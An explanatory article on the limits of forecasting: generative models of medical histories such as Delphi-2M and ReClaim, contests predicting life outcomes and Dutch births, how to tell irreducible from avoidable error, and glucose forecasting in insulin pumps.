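Polygenic scores add one kind of measurement to a short list of risk factors. A newer approach trains a large model on people's whole medical histories, without choosing the risk factors in advance. The best-known such model, Delphi-2M, was trained on records from about 400,000 people, and one of its successors on records from about 118 million. These models forecast most diseases better than age and sex alone do, but adding data has improved the forecasts only slightly. Researchers found similar limits when they tried to forecast births, school results and other life events, and they disagree about what the limits mean.

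### How Delphi-2M works

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict a person's next diagnosis from their earlier ones.

Delphi-2M treats a medical history as a list of diagnoses, each with the age at which it first appeared, such as asthma at 12, high blood pressure at 51 and type 2 diabetes at 58. The list can contain 1,256 diagnoses, which are broad categories from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, plus death. The model also receives the person's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but doesn't forecast them. Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis while their risks change, so the researchers inserted "no event" entries at random ages, one every five years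 on average.

For each possible event i, the network outputs a rate λᵢ. The model assumes that each event has a random waiting time with that rate, and that the earliest one becomes the next entry. This gives both the type of the next event and its timing:

P(next event is j) = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ

average wait until the next event = 1 / Σ λᵢ

Suppose a woman's rates are 0.02 a year for high blood pressure, 0.01 for cataracts and 0.07 for everything else together. The rates add up to 0.10, so her next new diagnosis will come in ten years on average, with a 20% chance of being high blood pressure. Her chance of being diagnosed with high blood pressure within a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. To simulate her future, the program draws a random waiting time for each event, adds the earliest event to her history, recalculates all the rates and repeats.

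The network has 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Shmatko and colleagues tried a range of sizes and found that about 2 million parameters worked best for the amount of data they had.

### How accurate Delphi-2M is

The researchers trained the model on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants up to the middle of 2020. They used another 100,639 participants to choose its settings and check its forecasts. They then ran two harder tests, each with a one-year gap between the last record the model received and the start of the forecast period. One used later diagnoses of UK Biobank participants, most of whom had been in the training set. The other used the records of 1.93 million Danes, with no retraining.

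| Test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, UK participants not in training | 0.76 |
| The same, ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| UK participants, after a one-year gap | 0.69 |
| Danish population, after a one-year gap | 0.67 |

These scores compare people of the same sex in the same five-year age band, so a model can't score well just by ranking older people above younger ones. That makes 0.70 more impressive than it looks, but it is still modest for predicting an individual's future. By the bell-curve method used above for an AUROC of 0.75, it means detecting about 18% of future patients at a 5% false-positive rate.

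The small drop in Denmark is good evidence that the model learned something about disease and not only about British records. The Danish data lacked smoking, drinking and body mass, which probably explains part of the drop.

Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, and it predicted death better than standard scores. It also generally beat a machine learning model that uses 67 blood and other biological measurements. But for diabetes, even with a person's past diagnoses, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

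The model predicted individual diagnoses only modestly better than age and sex alone. Shmatko and colleagues gave it the histories of about 63,600 people up to the age of 60 and simulated one future for each. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for simulations that used only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% of the model's were correct. The model did reproduce how common each disease was in the whole group at ages 70 to 75, as one would expect, since individual chance averages out across a large group.

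High AUROCs can coexist with many wrong forecasts because most diseases are rare. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) tests a rival to Delphi on UK Biobank data and reports AUROCs above 0.9 for the next disease, but F1 scores of only 18–20%. F1 combines precision, the share of positive forecasts that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

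F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a disease comes next in one out of 200 records, a model with an AUROC of 0.9 and a 5% false-positive rate would find 57% of the cases, but only about one in 19 of its flags would be correct.

### Why the next diagnosis is the easy part

The next entry in a medical record often concerns an illness that has already begun. For example, a patient may see a doctor about stomach pain, have a scan and get a more exact diagnosis a few weeks later. Just before one person was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, Delphi-2M estimated their risk of the disease at 19 times the usual level, mainly because of a run of digestive complaints. Some of these complaints may have been symptoms of the cancer. After the diagnosis, its forecast of the person's death rate rose almost ten thousandfold.

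Steps like these help explain the model's best result, an AUROC of 0.97 for death as the next event. Doctors know that a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer is likely to die soon. No model comes near 0.97 on the forecast that a healthy 60-year-old would want.

Shmatko and colleagues also warn that the model learned quirks of the data. UK Biobank combines hospital, family doctor and self-reported records, and some participants lack one or more of these sources. Sepsis appears mostly in hospital records, so the model predicts eight times the usual rate of sepsis for anyone with another hospital entry. That increase partly reflects real frailty and partly reflects whose hospital records are available. Participants were also healthier and richer than the British average, and they joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before 40. The researchers caution against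 treating the links between diseases as causal, and they say chance strongly influences forecasts for an individual.

### What larger models have added

Several groups have since built larger or differently designed models. In *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a close copy of Delphi-2M on 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a US health system with 11 hospitals. Its median AUROC for the next diagnosis was 0.871, compared with 0.657 for age and sex alone, but the next diagnosis came a median of only 42 days later. When the researchers used records up to the end of 2022 to forecast new diagnoses in 2024, the median AUROC fell to 0.713. They call this test prospective, although they already had the 2024 records.

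Giving the model every repeat diagnosis, instead of only the first of each kind, made its forecasts slightly worse on held-out patients and hardly changed them for 2024. Most repeats were new records of the same episode of illness, so they added little information.

The largest test of scale so far is *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its model, ReClaim, learned from the insurance claims of about 118 million Americans, roughly 300 times as many people as Delphi-2M learned from. ReClaim has 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 800 times as many as Delphi-2M, and its inputs include procedures, prescriptions and costs. The researchers compared its forecasts of new diagnoses at least a year ahead with those of Delphi and of a separate LightGBM decision-tree model for each disease.

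| Test data | ReClaim | Delphi | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, 2008–2022 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.663 |
| Claims, 2023 onward | 0.679 | 0.630 | 0.504 |
| EHRShot, a public set of hospital records | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.647 |
| Yale New Haven Health | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.638 |

ReClaim had the best average on every dataset, leading Delphi by 0.02 to 0.06. Ma and colleagues found that larger versions of ReClaim did better than smaller ones, but ReClaim also had more kinds of input, so size accounts for at most part of its lead. The comparison is only a partly independent test of Delphi because the developers of a rival model ran it.

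The way ReClaim was trained mattered more than its lead over Delphi. After the usual training to predict the next entry in a record, the researchers trained it again on the actual task, predicting new diagnoses at least a year ahead. This second stage added 0.138 to its score. Without it, ReClaim would have scored about 0.62, below Delphi, despite its huge size. Much of what a model learns from predicting the next entry concerns routine paperwork in the near future.

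All three methods did worse on data from 2023 onward, and the decision trees did no better than chance. This may be because changes in medical coding and care altered how records relate to illness, but the later test also allowed less time for diagnoses to appear.

Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* describes more encouraging evidence of stable rules. ALADYNOULLI, a statistical model that uses diagnoses, age and genetic risk, reduces 348 diseases to 21 underlying patterns. The patterns were very similar in three separate sets of records that together cover more than 683,000 people.

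### Which diseases the models forecast well

Zhu and colleagues' results for 2024 show where a medical history helps. The figures are average AUROCs within groups of the same age and sex.

| Type of diagnosis | Model | Age and sex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 0.747 | 0.631 |
| Mental disorders | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| Metabolic diseases | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Circulatory diseases | 0.720 | 0.655 |
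| Tumours | 0.657 | 0.641 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Death | 0.693 | 0.716 |

Conditions that recur or bring related conditions with them are among the easier ones to forecast. In Delphi-2M, a diagnosis mostly raises the rates of others in the same part of the disease classification, and the links between mental disorders remain clear after ten years. ReClaim also predicted mental disorders better than any other group, with an average AUROC of 0.82. Some of this predictability is probably relabelling. If a patient diagnosed with anxiety is diagnosed with depression two years later, the depression is recorded as a new disease, but the patient may not have a new problem.

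Slowly developing diseases also suit these models, especially when the records include something close to the cause. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) reports that its model, HealthFormer, predicted 27 of 30 outcomes better than age, sex and body mass index did. The gains were largest for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. All three develop over years, and smoking is the main cause of the first. Diabetes is the extreme case because HbA1c measures the process that defines the disease.

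The evidence on cancer is mixed. One of Delphi-2M's developers told Diagnostics World (2025) that certain cancers and heart attacks, for example, progress clearly and consistently. But for tumours as a whole, Zhu and colleagues' model barely improved on predictions from age and sex alone when forecasting a year ahead. Both can be true because an average over all tumours can hide a few predictable ones. Many cancers start with random mutations that no record contains, and the symptoms that reveal them may appear too late to help a forecast made a year ahead.

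Delphi-2M gives most people of the same age and sex nearly the same risk of asthma and arthrosis, so their histories add little to its predictions for these conditions. Pregnancy depends largely on people's plans, which medical records don't contain.

### Hundreds of life outcomes

Sociologists have asked the same question about lives more generally. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, returned to the American study that included Charles, whose school grades forecasters had failed to predict. They forecast 484 outcomes at age 15, compared with six in the earlier contest, using more than 15,000 variables recorded between birth and age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best using one set of families and scored it on another, because the model that performs best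 out of 15,160 on any one dataset will owe its lead partly to luck.

The median R² was 0.03, so the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than the error from guessing the average. For 31% of outcomes, R² was zero or below.

A few outcomes were much more predictable:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
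| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Skin colour | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

Most of these change slowly, and the study had measured them, or something close to them, at earlier ages. Simple models were also enough to forecast them. For height, a regression using only the child's sex had an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age nine raised it to 0.62, as good as the best of the thousands of models. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a one-variable regression was 0.01.

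Outcomes about only a parent were easier to forecast than those about only the child (median R² of 0.11 and 0.02), possibly because adults' circumstances are more settled. Scales that average several questions were also easier to forecast than other outcomes (0.06 compared with 0.02), probably because averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of how accurate such forecasts can be. Its results come from 2,121 families, which is few for 15,000 variables, because the researchers are keeping the other half of the sample for a final check. They also used standard methods, not newer ones such as models pretrained on many other tables of data.

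### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 people used information up to 2020 to forecast which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One set of teams had official registers on income, jobs, housing, education and family ties, with about 4 million people for training. The other had a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training set.

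The best register model had an F1 of 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child (recall), and 55% of the people it picked out had one (precision). The best survey model, trained on a tiny fraction of the cases, had an F1 of 0.76, with a recall of 66% and a precision of 91%. Part of the difference arises because births were more common in the survey sample, and F1 rises when the outcome is more common. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues put the survey model's F1 at 0.63 to 0.68, still above the register model's. The register model also had a larger squared error on the same group of people.

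The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A regression on those answers alone had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. Two of the stronger models did much worse without these questions, so the rest of the survey did not make up for their loss.

Both winners were ensembles of decision trees. On the registers, a transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned large language model each scored 0.57. The contest's demographic baseline, a regression on age, education, partnership and existing children, scored 0.19 on the registers, about a third of the winner's score. This difference overstates the gain because the baseline predicted a birth only if its probability exceeded 50%, which few people reach when 15% have a child, whereas the contestants could choose a lower threshold.

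### Length of life

Individual lifespan looks hard to forecast too. Cantrell and colleagues cite several studies that typically find low predictability, including a 2026 study by Badolato and others of longevity among older Americans surveyed in the Health and Retirement Study. Delphi-2M's very high score for death doesn't contradict this, because that score is for predicting death as the next event, often after a grave diagnosis.

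Models can find real differences in the risk of death and still say little about when a person will die. Suppose that everyone's risk of dying doubles with every seven years of age. Even a forecaster who knew the risk exactly at every age would face a spread in the age at death with a standard deviation of about 13 years. Now suppose that half the population has twice the risk of the other half at every age, a large difference by medical standards. The high-risk half will die seven years younger on average. A forecast that knows which half each person belongs to has an R² of

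3.5² / (3.5² + 13²) ≈ 0.07

because each group's average is only 3.5 years from the overall one. The same information would be valuable to an insurer or a public health planner, who need the average.

### What a failed forecast proves

Some researchers treat results like these as evidence that lives are inherently hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues describe low predictability as "not merely a limitation to overcome but a phenomenon to explain". Sivak and colleagues conclude that chance deserves a more central place in social theory. On this view, if well over a hundred researchers with excellent data and every common method get about the same score, the remaining error probably comes from unpredictability in the outcome itself.

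The computer scientist Ben Recht rejected the inference in 2025, arguing that a failed contest shows only that these measurements and these methods were not enough. Yan and Rahal raised a similar objection to calling the error in the school-grades contest irreducible.

The Dutch contest provides a good argument for Recht's side. If the organisers had offered only the registers, they would have seen very different methods converge on about 0.59, with 4 million training cases, and might have concluded that births can't be predicted any better than that. But one survey question about people's plans makes better predictions possible. Judging how predictable diabetes is from past diagnoses alone would be the same mistake, because it leaves out blood tests.

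If many methods fail to forecast an outcome from the same records, it becomes less likely that a better method for those records exists, and an agency that has only those records should lower its expectations. Concluding that nobody could forecast the outcome from any data requires separate evidence about how the outcome arises.

### Telling irreducible error from learning error

The noise floor is defined for a given set of measurements, so whether a model has reached the floor for its inputs is a separate question from whether other inputs would lower it. Several checks can help answer the first question.

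One way to check whether more data would help is to train the same model on samples of increasing size. Sivak and colleagues found that the register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people, so adding more people of the same kind would hardly help it. This result applies only to that type of model, and a more flexible one might gain more from extra people.

Another check is to compare different kinds of model and see whether they fail on the same cases. In the register contest, the top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining models didn't improve the score. This suggests that the registers don't contain the information needed to predict those births, or at least not in a form that any of the teams could extract. But contestants tend to share habits, so they may all have overlooked the same improvement. ReClaim's second stage of training, for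 example, would have been easy to overlook.

A model that does worse than a simpler one using only some of its inputs must have learning error. Zhu and colleagues' model receives age and sex, yet it predicted death and pregnancy less well than a baseline using only age and sex. The best possible model with the same inputs would do at least as well as the baseline, so at least that much of the error is avoidable. The same applies to outcomes for which Cantrell and colleagues found a negative R², since a perfect learner would do at least as well as predicting the average. The 31% figure therefore partly reflects how hard it is to learn from 2,121 families, although many of those outcomes may have a true limit close to zero.

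Researchers can also test a method on artificial data for which they know the answer. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 invented histories, trained a fresh copy on them and tested it on real people. Its average AUROC was 0.74, about three points below the original. If training on 400,000 real histories loses about as much accuracy as training on 400,000 invented ones, the original is also a few points below the best possible model with its inputs. This estimate is rough, partly because the invented histories left out smoking and body mass. The estimated gap is about the size of ReClaim's advantage, and far too small to raise a score of 0.70 to 0.95.

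The second question, whether better measurements would help, can be tested directly by adding some. Sivak and colleagues gave the survey model the register model's forecasts as an extra input, and its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available. So neither source alone contained all the information useful for prediction.

Where scientists understand the mechanism, they can instead estimate how much the outcome depends on chance. If a couple starts trying for a baby at the beginning of a three-year window, they must conceive within 27 months for the birth to fall inside it. With a 5% chance of conceiving each month, their chance of failing is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. Couples with the same age, health and plans may therefore have different outcomes, and researchers could not predict which couples will have a child from a survey taken at the start.

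Sivak and colleagues simulated whether people would have a child within three years, based on their age, whether they had a partner, whether they wanted a child, and chance. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. The researchers then trained a regression on the simulated people, giving it all three characteristics. Its F1 for the survey population was 0.94 if 1% of births came from failed contraception, and 0.86 if 17% did, which is the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned.

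The ceiling depends on what someone can measure. The simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, but a medical test might reveal some of them, which would raise the ceiling. The simulation also assumes that people never change their minds, separate or postpone, so the real ceiling for a forecast made in 2020 is probably lower. The best survey model scored 0.76, below the simulated ceiling. To reach that ceiling without losing precision, the model would have to find between 83% and 99% of the people who had a child, instead of 66%. The share found had risen by eight percentage points over the whole survey contest.

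## Blood glucose: a medical forecast that works over short times

Some medical forecasts cover only the next hour, so the outcome is soon known. A person with diabetes can wear a sensor that measures the glucose in the fluid under the skin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Even a forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead is useful, because it gives the person time to eat something sugary before their glucose falls too low.

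In type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures or death. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

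One person's sensor produces 105,120 readings a year. Neighbouring readings are nearly the same, so there are far fewer independent cases, but a year also includes about a thousand meals, each followed by a rise and fall in glucose. Heart attacks are too rare for one patient's record to provide that many examples. The main missing inputs are what the person is about to eat or do, which the sensor can't record.

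### The minimal model of glucose and insulin

The best-known mechanistic model of glucose dates from 1979 and 1980 and is the work of Richard Bergman, Claudio Cobelli and their colleagues, according to *Modeling the dynamics of glucose, insulin, and free fatty acids*. Its name, the minimal model, reflects its aim: to be the simplest set of equations that could account for how insulin and glucose change together (*Dimensional analysis of MINMOD leads to definition of the disposition index* gives this history). With a term for meals, as in *Modeling the effect of the cephalic phase of insulin secretion*, it has two equations:

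dG/dt = −[S_G + X] G + S_G G_b + R_a / (V_G × W)

dX/dt = −p₂ X + p₂ S_I (I − I_b)

G is the concentration of glucose in the blood, I is the concentration of insulin, and X is the effect of insulin on the body's tissues, which builds up and fades with a delay.

- In the first equation, glucose leaves the blood in proportion to how much is there. S_G is the rate at which it leaves when insulin is at its usual level, and X adds to that rate.
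- The term S_G G_b is the body's own supply of glucose. With no meal and the usual insulin, G settles at its resting value, G_b.
- R_a is the rate at which glucose from a meal enters the blood. Dividing it by the volume the glucose spreads through (V_G per kilogram, times body weight W) turns it into a change in concentration.
- In the second equation, X grows when insulin is above its usual level, I_b. S_I is the person's insulin sensitivity, and p₂ sets how quickly the effect appears.

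Four of these numbers, S_G, S_I, p₂ and V_G, are fitted to each person. In the studies pooled in *An Analysis of Glucose Effectiveness in Subjects*, researchers injected a dose of glucose and took 12 to 30 blood samples over three to six hours.

In an invented example, S_G is 0.02 per minute and glucose rests at 150 mg/dL. Extra insulin that eventually raises X to 0.01 per minute lowers glucose to 0.02 × 150 / 0.03 = 100 mg/dL. If p₂ is 0.02 per minute, X takes about 35 minutes to rise halfway, and glucose responds later still. A dose of insulin therefore mostly affects glucose an hour or more later.

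The same equations show how much meals matter. With V_G at 1.6 dL per kilogram, a 70 kg person's glucose spreads through 112 dL. A meal with 50 g of carbohydrate would raise the concentration by about 450 mg/dL if all of it entered at once and none was removed. Misjudging the meal by 10 g can throw off the predicted concentration by up to 90 mg/dL.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

Engineers who design insulin pumps need to know what a new dosing program will do before they try it on people. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for this from more detailed equations of the same kind, covering the stomach, the gut and the absorption of insulin. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor that makes errors, a controller that chooses doses, and a pump.

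The developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing parameters from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of automated dosing programs, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The simulator's results have agreed with measurements in people. Simulating one patient's day takes under two seconds, so a program can be tried on all 300 in ten minutes.

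The FDA accepts the simulator only for preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments. *Diabetes Technology* warns that a program that does well in simulation may not do well in patients, and that the simulator is best for trying extreme situations and ruling out bad designs. The simulator's equations can also be incomplete. The 2008 and 2013 versions produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, because they did not vary insulin sensitivity over the day. The 2017 version corrected this, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

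### How a pump uses a forecast

An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that connects them. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) describes a commercial system, Control-IQ. It raises or lowers the background flow of insulin, can stop the flow when it forecasts low blood glucose, and adds correction doses automatically. The user still has to request a dose for each meal.

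In *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) built a simple controller that uses glucose forecasts to choose insulin doses. After each meal, the controller draws 50 possible doses at random. For each one, it forecasts glucose over the next four hours and converts the forecast into a risk score that penalises both high and low values. It then gives the dose with the lowest risk. The forecast has to run for hours because a shorter one misses much of insulin's delayed effect and leads to overdosing.

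A pump that recalculates at every reading replaces its hour-ahead forecast eleven times before the hour is up. Some programs also update their model of the patient, a simple case of what *Medical digital twins* (Sadée, Testa and colleagues, 2025) calls a digital twin.

### Learned forecasts against "no change"

The natural baseline is "no change", which forecasts that glucose will stay at its latest reading. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared errors, in mg/dL) from three recent comparisons. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used pooled public records of people with type 1 diabetes who wear pumps. Namazi and Shakeri used four trials of automated pumps. *GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used CGMacros, a dataset of people without type 1 diabetes, some healthy and some with raised glucose.

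| Data | Minutes ahead | "No change" | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled records, type 1 | 30 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Pooled records, type 1 | 60 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| Trial, ages 14–71 | 60 | 27.9 | 22.0 |
| Trial, ages 6–13 | 60 | 37.9 | 30.7 |
| Trial, ages 2–5 | 60 | 37.7 | 29.5 |
| Trial, ages 6–79 | 60 | 31.2 | 24.1 |
| CGMacros | 30 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| CGMacros | 60 | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| CGMacros | 120 | 38.0 | 26.9 |

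At an hour ahead, the best learned model cut the error by 19–23% in every dataset, although the models and patients differed, which is a real but modest gain. In the pooled records at 30 minutes, a linear regression with about a thousand parameters achieved two thirds of the improvement of the winning network, which had 819,000. Continuing the latest trend in a straight line was worse than predicting no change, with an error of 30.6 at 30 minutes, because glucose keeps changing direction.

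Based on figures in Luo, Kumbara and colleagues (2024), *A Large Sensor Foundation Model Pretrained on Continuous Glucose Monitor Data*, glucose in type 1 diabetes varies within a day by a standard deviation of roughly 48 mg/dL. Relative to that variation, the best model for the pooled records has an R² of about 0.83 at 30 minutes and 0.53 at an hour. These values are rough because the two sets of patients differ, but they are far above the median R² of 0.03 for life outcomes at age 15.

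Some published errors are much lower than those in the table, and many are hard to believe. According to *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (2026), one group had an error of 6.5 mg/dL when forecasting 80 to 90 minutes ahead. In the pooled records, a forecast of no change has an error nearly that large after five minutes. One possible cause is smoothing the sensor record before forecasting. If the smoothing uses readings from after the forecast is made, the model receives part of the answer.

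### Large pretrained models

Several groups have trained large networks on glucose records the way others train language models, by predicting the next reading. Luo and colleagues trained theirs, CGM-LSM, on about 16 million records from 592 patients. On OhioT1DM, a public dataset from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, its errors were 9.0 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, 15.9 for one hour and 26.9 for two hours.

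These errors are averages over the whole period up to the horizon, including the first few minutes, which are easy to predict. Scored this way, a "no change" forecast in the pooled records would have an error of about 18 at 30 minutes instead of 26. Luo and colleagues report a 49% improvement at an hour over the best competing network, but the competitors were weak. A standard recurrent network had an error of 36 at 30 minutes on OhioT1DM, where Sun and colleagues measured 24 for "no change".

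General-purpose forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of time series, are another option. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, tested four of them on eight glucose datasets. Without further training, the models did not consistently beat simpler ones trained on glucose data, such as a regularised linear regression. Further training on glucose data cut the error of one model, Chronos-Bolt, by 6.5–18.4%.

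Sun and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write and run a new analysis of the person's glucose, heart rate, activity and meals for each forecast. In one case, someone had logged a meal three minutes earlier, too recently for their glucose to have responded. The program found five earlier lunches and dinners with more than 50 g of carbohydrate and based its forecast on how glucose had behaved after them. The average error over four horizons up to two hours was 22.5 mg/dL, against 23.5 for Chronos-2, the best conventional model given the same information. The lead is fragile, because the test had only nine participants and replacing Opus 5 with other language models raised the error by 1.1 to 5.2 mg/dL.

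That study gives stronger evidence that using more of a person's own past data improves the forecast. Giving the models everything recorded so far (typically five or six days) instead of the last 12 hours cut the average error by 3.6 mg/dL for the language model and 3.9 for Chronos-2. Adding meals, heart rate and activity cut it by a further 1.4 and 0.3, respectively.

Other pretrained models serve broader purposes. GluFormer, from *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*, was trained on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults, mostly without diabetes. Its summaries of a person's glucose patterns improved the prediction of outcomes in clinical trials. Google Research's *GlucoFM foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring* reports a small model that adapts well to new groups of patients from little data.

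### Where the forecast fails

Meals cause the largest errors. In Sun and colleagues' test, the language model's one-hour forecasts made after a meal had an error of 31.0 mg/dL with glucose data alone and 26.5 mg/dL with the other records added. Zhang and colleagues found that meal data cut the error by about 15% after meals but only 3% overall. The benefit depends on someone logging the meal, and people with type 1 diabetes often misjudge the carbohydrate or forget to enter it.

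Exercise makes the muscles take up more glucose, and its effect varies from one session to the next. The extra records improved the language model's forecasts by only 0.5 mg/dL after exercise, and not at all when a meal and exercise were combined. Illness usually makes the body less sensitive to insulin, often for days, so an S_I fitted before the illness is too high. Engineers sometimes extend the minimal model with a single disturbance term for meals, exercise and everything else it leaves out, which a program has to estimate from sensor readings after the fact.

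The sensor also lags behind the blood. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* uses a simple equation for this, which without its scaling factor is

dS/dt = (G − S) / τ

where S is the sensor reading, G is blood glucose and τ is the lag. If τ is 10 minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, so it can show a safe 85 when the blood is at 65. The errors in the table leave this out, because they compare forecasts with later sensor readings.

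Low glucose matters most but is rare in the data. Jeffries and colleagues found that when glucose fell in the lowest range, straight-line extrapolation beat every learned model up to 30 minutes ahead. This comparison groups cases by outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here, as it did to record-breaking weather.

Namazi and Shakeri's test is fairer because it accounts for false alarms. They set each model's alarm to give about two false alarms per patient per day, then counted the episodes of low blood glucose it predicted at least 15 minutes ahead. On average, the learned models predicted 49.5% of the lows that began within half an hour after a dose and 67.6% of the others. They predicted 78–92% of all lows in the trial of people aged 14 to 71, but only 31–50% in children aged two to five.

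### Doses that nobody gave

Choosing a dose requires more than a forecast of what will happen. The controller must also predict what would happen under doses the patient has never taken, and ordinary records may not contain the information needed to do that.

Suppose that 10 g of carbohydrate raises a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, that one unit of insulin lowers it by 40, and that the person always takes one unit per 10 g. Glucose then ends up about where it started, whatever the size of the meal. A model in which food and insulin both do nothing fits this record as well as the true one. So does a model in which food lowers glucose and insulin raises it by the same amount. A few meals with an unusual dose would distinguish these models from the true one, but another ten years of the same habit would not.

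Lee and colleagues showed the consequences on ten simulated adults. They compared a recurrent network with the forecaster from Loop, an open-source pump program. Loop's forecaster is a mechanistic model with separate rules for how insulin lowers glucose and how food raises it, and a few settings per person. On records of ordinary dosing, the network's error at 30 minutes was 11.6 mg/dL, against 18.5 for Loop. But when the forecasts were used to choose doses, glucose stayed in the target range 77% of the time with the network and 86% with Loop.

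The reason was the unfamiliar doses. Four hours ahead, the network's error was 22.7 for combinations of meal and dose like those in its training data, and 62.8 for other combinations. Loop's errors for the same two groups were 48.7 and 50.4. The simulator's equations resemble Loop's, which probably gave Loop an advantage. Lee and colleagues expect learned models to do better eventually if researchers train them to separate the effects of meals and doses.

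Automated pumps create a second problem. They give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so in their records more insulin is associated with higher glucose afterwards. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulated records, this correlation was +0.45. When they changed only the background insulin and held everything else fixed, the correlation was −0.93. Six of the seven forecasters they trained, including a simple linear one, had learned the misleading pattern. For changes in background insulin, these six predicted the wrong direction of the effect four hours later in more than 90% of cases. The seventh ignored insulin. Several did better on single extra doses, but the best learned model still picked the best of 14 options only 31% of the time.

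### Why frequent correction is enough

Pumps work despite errors of 20 or 30 mg/dL because they can respond to their mistakes. Suppose that glucose is 100 mg/dL above target and the model assumes that one unit lowers it by 50. If a unit really lowers it by 40, the calculated two units leave a gap of 20, and the next correction leaves a gap of 4. In general, after n rounds,

remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − f × r)ⁿ

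where r is the true effect of insulin divided by the assumed effect, and f is the share of the calculated dose that the pump actually gives.

Giving too much insulin is more dangerous than giving too little, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. If a person is 100 mg/dL above target and the model assumes that a unit lowers glucose by 50, the calculated dose is two units. If a unit really lowers glucose by 70, that dose takes the person 40 below target, while 60% of it would leave them 16 above. A cautious pump can therefore tolerate a model that is 40% wrong about the strength of insulin. Each new dose has to allow for insulin that is still working, since otherwise the doses pile up.

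Correction can't repair a model that has the direction of insulin's effect wrong, because r in the formula is then negative and the gap grows with every round. For a pump, it matters more that the forecast is roughly right about what insulin does than that it is precise about the next half hour.

### Pumps that need no meal announcements

Correction is hardest when the user doesn't enter meals into the pump. The pump can then detect a meal only once glucose starts to rise, and insulin acts slowly. In Loop's default settings for adults, insulin's effect peaks 75 minutes after the dose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 systematic review, lists detecting unannounced meals among the most complex problems in the field.

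CamAPS HX, one such system, needs no carbohydrate counting and works out the user's insulin sensitivity by itself, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a randomised trial in which 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis used it for 20 days and their usual insulin treatment for another 20. Glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with CamAPS HX and 37.7% with usual treatment, and low glucose was rare in both periods. The trial compared the system with usual treatment, so its results can't separate the benefit of automation from the drawback of giving the system no meal information.

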